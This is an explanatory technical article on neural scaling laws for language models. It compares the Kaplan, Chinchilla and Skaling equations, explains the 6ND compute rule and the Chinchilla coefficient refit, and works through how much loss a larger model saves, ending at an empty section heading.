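# Using scaling laws to estimate how much a larger model improves

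## What a scaling law relates: parameters, data, compute and loss

A neural scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a neural network's prediction error to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Developers of large language models rely on these equations because it is usually feasible to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). So they train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they have in mind. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curve to more than 400 models, then trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

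### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about a trillion words. D stands for the number of tokens used in training.

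The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N is how many there are. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, nearly all of them are in large matrices (grids of numbers). The model computes its probabilities by multiplying a numerical version of the text by one matrix after another. For a transformer of the usual proportions, Kaplan and colleagues estimate N as about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, where the width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the model. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters. This count excludes the table that converts tokens into numbers, because Kaplan and colleagues found cleaner trends without it. Other researchers include the table, which makes a noticeable difference for small models.

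Training starts with random parameter values. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program compares them with the tokens that followed. The program then calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the result, and makes that change. Kaplan and colleagues used about half a million tokens per step and 250,000 steps in most of their runs.

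The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct token (p = 1) and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The model's loss L is the average over many tokens, measured in nats.

A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%, for the right token, which is roughly the chance of guessing correctly among seven or eight equally likely candidates. This probability is a geometric average, so the probabilities for individual tokens can vary widely. For example, a model that gives one right token a probability of 50% and the next 3.7% has an average loss of 2 nats over the two. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

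A small drop in loss can make a long passage much more probable under the model. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 15.0%. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the probability of a 100-token passage rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Users may still not notice a difference in the model's answers, because loss is only loosely related to useful abilities.

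The relevant loss is the loss on text the model was not trained on, because a model can memorise text it has processed many times. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens to measure it. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than any of their runs could use up, so every batch was new to the model and the training loss could stand in for the test loss. Loss per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so comparing models with different vocabularies requires converting their losses first.

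### Power laws and the floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, which the exponent determines. As an invented example, suppose 1.7 nats of a model's loss stay the same at any model size, while the rest depends on size and is 1 nat at a billion parameters. If that part shrinks with an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters divides it by 10^0.3, or about 2.

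| Parameters | Part that shrinks (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 billion | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 1.825 |

The first tenfold increase adds 9 billion parameters and lowers the loss by half a nat, while the last adds 900 billion and lowers it by only an eighth of a nat. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the part of the loss that shrinks forms a straight line, and much of the appeal of scaling laws is that one can extend this line with a ruler.

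The 1.7 nats in the example are the irreducible loss, written E, and the rest is the reducible loss. Some loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. After "She was born in the town of", even a perfect predictor must spread probability across many towns. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the average uncertainty that remains even with perfect prediction. In practice, researchers estimate E by fitting a curve, and no one has observed it directly. Its value depends on the kind of text and how that text is split into tokens.

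Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor. They noted that one must exist, but saw no sign of the curve flattening within the range of their runs. Their exponent for model size is 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the total loss by 0.95. Taken literally, this means that halving the loss would require about 9,000 times as many parameters. An exponent for the total loss is not comparable with one for the reducible loss alone. In the table above, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.3 throughout, but fitting the total loss without a floor would give 0.09 from the first two rows and 0.03 from the last two. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same effect in real fits, where leaving out the floor could make exponents too small by more than a factor of two.

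The reducible loss has two sources. A model with a limited number of parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even with perfect training, and a model trained on a limited amount of text falls short because it could have learned more from additional text. Adding parameters reduces only the first shortfall, and adding data reduces only the second. If the model grows while the amount of data stays fixed, the loss therefore levels off above E, at a value that depends on the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that performance improved predictably as long as they scaled parameters and data together, but that returns diminished when they held one of the two fixed.

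### Six operations per parameter per token

The remaining quantity is training compute, C, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. For a standard transformer, C ≈ 6ND.

The forward pass is the calculation that turns the text into probabilities. Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, and the computer uses each parameter once per token. It multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. For example, a layer that turns 3 incoming numbers into 2 outgoing ones has 6 parameters and needs about 12 operations.

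Learning requires a second calculation in the opposite direction. Backpropagation, the standard method, starts from the loss at the model's output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find out how much each number along the way contributed to the error. At every layer it involves two matrix multiplications. One establishes how the loss would respond to changes in the layer's inputs; since those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, this is the error that passes back to it. The other multiplication establishes how the loss would respond to changes in the layer's own parameters, which is what the program needs in order to adjust them. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the size of both from the dimensions of the matrices and shows that each takes exactly as many operations as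 the forward multiplication. So the bill per parameter per token is:

- 2 operations for the forward pass,
- 2 for passing the error back,
- 2 for computing the weight changes.

For the tiny layer that is 36 operations per token.

The rule leaves out two details. The first layer doesn't need to pass the error back, because no layer comes before it. Training also requires operations to update the parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning, counts about 18 per parameter with Adam, a widely used update method. But the update happens once per batch rather than once per token, so it adds almost nothing to the total when a batch has half a million tokens. When Epoch AI measured several networks with a profiler, the backward pass took close to twice as many operations as the forward pass in deep networks with large batches, though in unusual designs it took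 between an equal number and three times as many.

A larger omission is in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in its context. Part of this computation uses no parameters, so 6ND leaves it out, and the compute it takes per token grows with the length of the context. According to How To Scale Your Model, this part adds a fraction of about T/8W to the total, where T is the context length in tokens and W is the width of the model. With a width of 8,192, it adds 3% at a context of 2,048 tokens. At around 64,000 tokens, it takes as much compute as everything else combined, so 6ND gives only about half the total.

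For Chinchilla the rule gives

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP,

divided equally among the three parts at 1.96 × 10²³ each. A machine that kept up a quadrillion operations per second would need almost 19 years. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same budget as an earlier and larger model, Gopher, and their own more detailed count puts that budget at 5.76 × 10²³, within about 2% of the rule's figure. The agreement is partly luck. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, 6ND comes to 5.04 × 10²³, which is 12% too low. Errors of this size do little harm to an estimate of loss, because a small exponent turns a 12% error in scale into an error of a few percent in the reducible part.

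### Where the laws came from

Power laws for learning are older than large language models. Theoretical work from the early 1990s predicted that error would fall as a power of the number of training examples, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu measured the curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They found power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, but the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, much smaller than the theory predicted. Better model designs shifted a curve downwards but did not change its slope. With very little data, the models did hardly better than guessing, and with enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten again as it reached the irreducible error.

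These curves related error only to the amount of data, so a developer could not use them to predict how well a model of a given size would perform. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) fitted the error as a joint function of model size and data size, for both images and text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues did the same for transformer language models on a far larger scale and added compute as a variable. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In the same year Tom Henighan, one of Kaplan's co-authors, and colleagues extended the approach to images, video and mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues then disputed Kaplan's advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, but not the finding that power laws describe the loss.

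Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. They summarise results from a particular family of models trained on a particular mix of text, so a change of architecture or data generally calls for a new fit. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) warns that even the exponents need not be universal, since they can depend on how researchers prepared the data, and that the form of the equation may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. Somewhat reassuringly, when Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on web text and tested them on books and Wikipedia, the losses differed by a roughly constant amount but improved in parallel as the models grew.

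Researchers have not settled why the loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the cause as unclear. One popular explanation is that word frequencies follow a power law, and if a model learns common regularities before rare ones, each further improvement depends on rarer ones. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law by training small transformers to predict the next stop of a random walk through a network of about 8,000 randomly connected points. These data contained no power law, yet the loss still fell as a power law in both parameters and data. The data still matter, because the exponent for model size changed steadily as the researchers moved from simple artificial text to real language.

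There is no theory to predict where the straight line ends. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that without one, it is hard to know when to trust the equations. Confidence in a prediction therefore has to depend on how well the curve fits and how far it is extrapolated beyond the fitted runs.

Even so, the equations let developers estimate gains they would otherwise have to guess. Two thirds of Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10²³ operations went into the backward pass. If a new learning algorithm needed fewer than 6 operations per parameter per token, the same machines could train a model with more than 70 billion parameters in the same time, and developers could use the equations to estimate how much better that model would be.

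## Choosing the equation and its coefficients

To estimate how much a larger model improves, you need an equation that gives the loss from N and D together, and you need its coefficients. There are three main equations to choose from. Kaplan and colleagues published one in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published another in 2022, which most researchers call the Chinchilla law. In August 2026, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta published a third, in *Skaling*, that combines features of the first two.

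| Equation | Form | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D | To understand older work, not for new estimates |
| Chinchilla | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | When tokens and parameters are in roughly the usual proportion |
| Skaling | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | When fitting new runs, above all if some models are large or small for their data |

Kaplan's and Chinchilla's equations are special cases of the Skaling equation. Setting k = 1 gives Chinchilla's, and setting β = 1 and E = 0 gives Kaplan's. The choice among the three depends on whether the loss has a floor and whether the benefit of extra parameters varies with the amount of data.

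### The Kaplan equation and its advice

Kaplan and colleagues fitted α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the loss is (N_c/N)^0.076, while with an unlimited model it is (D_c/D)^0.103. When both are finite, the outer exponent couples the two terms, so extra parameters help less when data are scarce. The values of N_c and D_c depend on the vocabulary, so they have no fundamental meaning.

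The advice that made the paper influential came from a companion equation, in which the number of training steps S takes the place of the data:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76.

The exponent for steps is about ten times the exponent for parameters. The loss due to short training therefore shrinks quickly, and after a while the same compute reduces the loss more if it is spent on a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large models and stop while the loss is still about 10% above its final level. The best model size then grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Many developers similarly increased model size much more than training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing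 NLG 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, following Kaplan and colleagues' advice would mean using between 500 and 800 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, and at most about 200 billion tokens. But Kaplan and colleagues had already found a contradiction in this region. Under their advice, data grow so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss that so little data should allow. The two predictions cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, a range that includes Chinchilla's budget. Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to fail at or before the crossing point.

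### The Chinchilla equation

Hoffmann and colleagues gave each source of loss its own term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The second term is the loss added by limited parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between parameters (N) and data (D) in three ways, using models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

- **Lowest point of the training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss.
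- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each on models of different sizes. A small model gets many tokens for the money and a large one few, so the loss plotted against size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and read off the bottom.
- **Fitting the equation.** They adjusted A, B, E, α and β until the equation matched the final losses of all the runs, with an error measure (the Huber loss) that limits the influence of outliers.

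| Method | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted equation | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With equal exponents, ten times the compute means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

The split for the fitted equation follows from a short calculation. Since C = 6ND, a fixed budget leaves D = C/6N, and the loss depends on N alone:

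L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, then, the two reducible parts are equal once each is weighted by its exponent. If the exponents are similar, limited size and limited data each account for about half of the reducible loss. Solving for N and D gives

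N_opt = G(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The term with the smaller exponent is the harder one to shrink, so its variable takes the larger share of any increase in compute.

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, about a quarter of Gopher's size or less. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, with the same compute as Gopher but more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

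This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, although Chinchilla also differed in having a better optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates) and a slightly different vocabulary. Two large models also cannot establish an exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues had no test runs at intermediate scales, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law implies.

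### Why the two disagreed

Both groups trained ordinary transformers on ordinary text, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 needed an explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how large a change each training step makes. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only near the end of that decline. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all models. A model measured after 10 billion tokens still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than a schedule of the right length would have given, which made short training runs look less useful than they were.

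That effect on the loss explains little of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected one thing at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and ran every experiment on two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
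|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84–0.86 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50–0.52 |

(The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size. Porian and colleagues reproduced the adjusted figure too, at 0.72.)

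The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embedding table, which they also left out. Looking up a token in a table takes almost no compute, but the last layer is a large matrix multiplication. Omitting it understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90% for the smallest. This difference makes the line from small compute budgets to large ones too steep.

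Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was longer than an entire efficient training run, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. The batch size of half a million tokens caused a similar problem, because a small model trained on an efficient number of tokens would get only a few hundred steps. Both problems made small models appear to need more data than they do, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly with scale than it does.

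After making all their corrections, Porian and colleagues predicted an optimal model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. They used a constant learning rate, so learning rate decay can't be the cause of the Chinchilla exponent. Decay still lowers the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets. Their experiments were much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and they tuned their settings for 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the answer they got. They checked for this and judged the effect small.

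Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same explanation without large training runs. They rewrote the Chinchilla equation in terms of parameters outside the embedding table and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan and colleagues had used. Fitting the best model size as a power of compute gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The relationship isn't an exact power law because the embedding table's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. In their approximation, the table holds half of all parameters in a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, but a negligible share in a very large one. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left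 out the embeddings.

So the disagreement arose mostly from how researchers trained small models and counted their parameters, and the Chinchilla exponents hold up. Anyone using the equations should check which parameters N includes. The Chinchilla coefficients are for total parameters, which Pearce and Song recommend using in general. They also recommend including a floor in equations that relate loss to compute.

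### The corrected Chinchilla coefficients

The Chinchilla paper itself also contained an error. Its first two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used, but the coefficients from its third method implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the conflict to how the coefficients were fitted.

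Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they recovered them from a chart. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs, and they fitted the same equation to 240 of them. They left out the five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far higher than those of other models with similar compute.

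| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

They found two faults in the original numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over the runs instead of summing it, and on that scale the optimisation program stopped before it reached the best fit. The original team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the reported interval for the exponent a was only 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs. The other fault was rounding. The published paper gives β as 0.28, while its source file has 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that difference changes the data term by 13%.

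The correction changes the recommended model considerably. Putting each set of coefficients into the formula for the best split at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP gives:

| Coefficients | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as rounded in the paper | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

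Only the refit agrees with the other two methods and with the model Hoffmann and colleagues built. Its exponent a is 0.513, so parameters and tokens should grow at almost the same rate. The ratio of tokens to parameters is still far from certain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that 4 to 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with their fit at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The standard errors on A and B are large, at 26% and 62% of the values, because changes in the coefficients and exponents can offset each other. A higher β with a higher B gives nearly the same curve over the range of the data. The five numbers are therefore usable only as a set. Combining B from one fit with β from another gives nonsense, and rounding can too. For example, rounding the refit's β to 0.37 would shrink the data term by 11% at 1.4 trillion tokens.

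Leaving out the five runs also changes the coefficients. Including them raises B to 12,530, β to 0.452 and E to 1.89, and makes the standard error of B five times as large. Besiroglu and colleagues report a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this version, but its printed coefficients give about 6 at Chinchilla's budget, so it is safer not to use this version. All five runs trained models that were very large for their data, and the next objection to the equation applies to such models.

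### Whether parameters and data interact

The Chinchilla equation adds a parameter term and a data term, so going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a model with 100 million parameters as for one with 10 billion. That is hard to believe, because a small model has less room to store what it could learn from the extra text.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested the assumption directly by training models of several sizes on different amounts of unique text. The gap in loss between training on less and more text widened as the models grew, but under the Chinchilla equation it should stay constant.

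Videau and colleagues looked for the same effect across whole grids of training runs. They used neighbouring runs to estimate the mixed derivative of the loss, which measures how the benefit of extra parameters changes as data increase. This derivative is zero everywhere under any equation that adds a parameter term to a data term. They found that it was non-zero across the grids and mostly negative, meaning that parameters and data lower the loss more together than their separate effects would suggest.

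Their remedy is to put both terms inside a power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k is below 1, adding parameters lowers the loss more if data are plentiful. With the coefficients that Videau and colleagues fitted to their largest grid, doubling a model from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by about a third more at 100 billion tokens than at 10 billion. Adding a product term in N and D to the Chinchilla sum could also match this interaction, but the term would need a negative coefficient, and the equation would then predict that very large models with little data get worse as they grow. The outer exponent avoids this problem. It also leaves the formula for the compute-optimal split unchanged, because raising the sum to a power doesn't move its lowest point. Busbridge and colleagues used the same form earlier, in 2025, in work on training small models from large ones, but they didn't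 study the interaction.

Videau and colleagues compared the equations on two grids. Farseer, a public set of runs from an earlier study, has 404 combinations of 25 model sizes (100 million to 6.4 billion parameters) with up to 512 billion tokens. SK-Grid, their own, has 134 combinations of 15 sizes (134 million to 4.9 billion) with up to 316 billion tokens. They fitted each equation to part of a grid and predicted the rest, along with a few larger runs: seven for Farseer, of up to 25 billion parameters, and three for SK-Grid, of up to 10.8 billion. The average errors, as percentages of the total loss, were:

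| Runs to predict | Chinchilla, Farseer | Skaling, Farseer | Chinchilla, SK-Grid | Skaling, SK-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

These percentages can be large compared with the effect of model size. On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 5% is 0.1 nats, which is more than the 0.08 nats due to Chinchilla's limited number of parameters in the refit. The new equation's advantage is large on SK-Grid but almost disappears for the most distant Farseer runs.

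It is also weak on the data behind the Chinchilla equation, where the fitted k was about 0.77, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 on the main grids, and the two equations were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that the training recipe may be partly responsible, since poorly tuned runs can hide or distort an interaction. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) provides independent support for the Skaling equation. It found that the Chinchilla equation fitted poorly at extreme values of N and D, and that the Skaling equation better predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit.

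Some implications of the new equation, Skaling, remain unsettled. When it is fitted to the Farseer runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, reaching between 20 and 40 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinchilla equation fitted to the same runs gives about 380 at that compute. On SK-Grid, the Skaling fit implies that the ratio rises with compute. Switching from Chinchilla to Skaling also lowers the estimated loss floor, E, from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid and from 0.45 to almost zero on Farseer. Videau and colleagues do not take the near-zero floor to mean that text is perfectly predictable. A low k and a high E flatten the curve in much the same way, and none of their runs came close enough to the floor to tell the two apart. Because the equations give different floors, they also give different values for "reducible loss", and comparing it across them is a mistake.

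The interaction matters most for models with many parameters and few training tokens, which lie in a corner of the grid. A learning algorithm that needs less compute tends to lead to such models if the supply of text stays the same. If k is below 1, extra parameters lower the loss less in that corner than in the middle of the grid. An equation that ignores the interaction will therefore tend to predict too low a loss for these models and exaggerate the gain from making them even larger.

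### Which coefficients to use

Coefficients carry over poorly from one set-up to another, so it is best to fit an equation to one's own training runs. Small runs take little compute compared with the model they inform. One of the scaling experiments by Porian and colleagues took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of Chinchilla's budget. Videau and colleagues reduced the compute further by training only along two edges of the grid: small models on many different amounts of data, and models of many sizes on little data. When fitted to 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of such runs, the Skaling equation's predictions for models trained with about 10²² FLOP were off by 1.2% on average. The Chinchilla equation was off by almost 15%, so training only along the edges is safe only with the coupled form.

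The mistakes in the earlier papers suggest how to set up the runs:

- count all parameters and the compute of the last layer;
- scale the warmup with the model, and tune the batch size and learning rate for each size;
- start the fit from many different initial values, and let it run until it converges;
- keep the largest runs out of the fit and check the prediction against them;
- record the coefficients to four significant figures or more.

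A developer who keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed can use a simpler equation. At a fixed ratio near the optimum, a power law in compute with a floor predicted the Farseer runs that used the most compute slightly better than the Skaling equation did, with an error of 0.77% versus 0.88%. But this power law cannot predict the effect of increasing only the number of parameters.

Without runs of one's own, the sensible default is the Chinchilla equation with the refitted coefficients:

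L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

It suits only comparable models, meaning standard transformers that use every parameter for every token, are trained for one pass through a broad mixture of text, and have a ratio not too far from 20 tokens per parameter. N is the total parameter count. The Skaling coefficients are a poor substitute because they differ so much between grids. Even the refit requires a long extrapolation to reach Chinchilla, which used 45 times as much compute as the refit's largest runs, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

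The example of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens meets these conditions, with 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the parameters while keeping the same text lowers the ratio to 10, which is still reasonable. A tenfold increase lowers it to 2, where the equation's estimate is better treated as an upper limit on the gain.

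## Calculating the gain from a larger model

The gain from a larger model is the current model's loss minus the larger model's loss, both calculated from a scaling-law equation and its coefficients. The losses in the main example are calculated from the refitted Chinchilla equation, not measured on trained models. They have three or four digits so that readers can check the arithmetic, but the fit is much less precise.

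### The starting point

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives:

- parameter term: 482.01/(70 × 10⁹)^0.3478 = 482.01/5,915 ≈ 0.0815
- data term: 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 2085.43/27,737 ≈ 0.0752
- loss: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974 nats

The reducible loss is therefore about 0.157 nats, or 8% of the total. Slightly more than half of it comes from the limited number of parameters, and the rest from the limited amount of text.

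At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by about 0.00028 nats, and 1% more tokens would lower it by almost exactly as much. Either change adds 1% to the compute, so the model is close to compute-optimal. Videau and colleagues used this equality to find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens from the slopes of measured losses, without fitting an equation.

### Ten times the compute, spent in two ways

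Suppose the developer now has ten times the compute, 5.88 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could use the increase entirely for parameters and train a 700-billion-parameter model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Or it could choose balanced growth, multiplying both parameters and tokens by √10 (about 3.16), and train a 221-billion-parameter model on 4.4 trillion tokens.

If the number of parameters grows tenfold and the amount of training data stays the same, the parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478 = 2.23, from 0.0815 to 0.0366, while the data term stays at 0.0752. The loss falls by about 0.045 nats, to 1.929.

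With balanced growth, the parameter term shrinks by a factor of only 1.49, to 0.0546, but the data term also shrinks, by a factor of 1.52, to 0.0493. The loss falls by about 0.053 nats, to 1.921.

The difference of 0.008 nats looks trivial, but it is expensive in compute. To see how expensive, find the factor K by which balanced growth would have to raise compute to reach the same loss as the 700-billion-parameter model:

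0.0815/K^0.1739 + 0.0752/K^0.1829 = 0.0366 + 0.0752.

The exponents are half of α and β because parameters and tokens each grow by √K. The solution is K ≈ 6.65. Ten times the parameters on the same text uses 10 times the compute, but gives the same improvement as using about 6.65 times the compute to increase parameters and tokens by the same factor. A model with about 180 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens would do as well as the 700-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would take a third less compute to train and about a quarter as much to process each token after training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the same kind of conversion to express the benefit of switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's as a multiple of compute.

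The table repeats the calculation for other factors. All its figures are calculated from the fit, and the gains are in nats.

| Increase in compute | Gain, parameters only | Gain, balanced growth | Balanced compute that matches parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.026 | 0.028 | 2.75× |
| 10× | 0.045 | 0.053 | 6.65× |
| 100× | 0.065 | 0.088 | 20× |

For a threefold increase in compute, the division between parameters and tokens hardly affects the loss, because near the best split, adding either one helps about equally. But each further increase in parameters reduces a term that is already smaller, while the data term stays the same. At a hundredfold increase, adding only parameters wastes four fifths of the compute, because 20 times the original compute, split well between parameters and tokens, would have achieved the same loss.

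The parameter-only column probably overstates the gain, and increasingly so in the lower rows. Ten times the parameters leaves 2 tokens per parameter, and a hundred times leaves 0.2. Besiroglu and colleagues left the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter out of their fit, and some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. The coupling between parameters and data also suggests a smaller gain, though it is weak in the Chinchilla runs.

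### The ceiling on adding only parameters

As the number of parameters grows without limit, the parameter term goes to zero and the data term doesn't change, so the loss approaches 1.8172 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.892. Without more data, adding parameters can lower the loss by at most 0.0815 nats.

Most of the achievable gain comes from the first increases in model size. Multiplying the parameters by 7.3 halves the parameter term. Reducing the term by 90% takes 750 times the original number of parameters, or about 52 trillion, and reducing it by 99% takes more than half a million times the original number.

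Balanced growth reaches the same loss of 1.892 with about 62 times the original compute, using roughly 550 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. By this equation, this model would match an infinitely large one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size is close to compute-optimal for its data, since Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their training curves that a compute-optimal model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens.

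The gain from adding only text is also limited. If the model stays at 70 billion parameters, more text can lower the loss by at most 0.0752 nats. Raising the limit on the gain from adding only parameters requires new text, because repeated text helps less.

### The exponent for balanced growth

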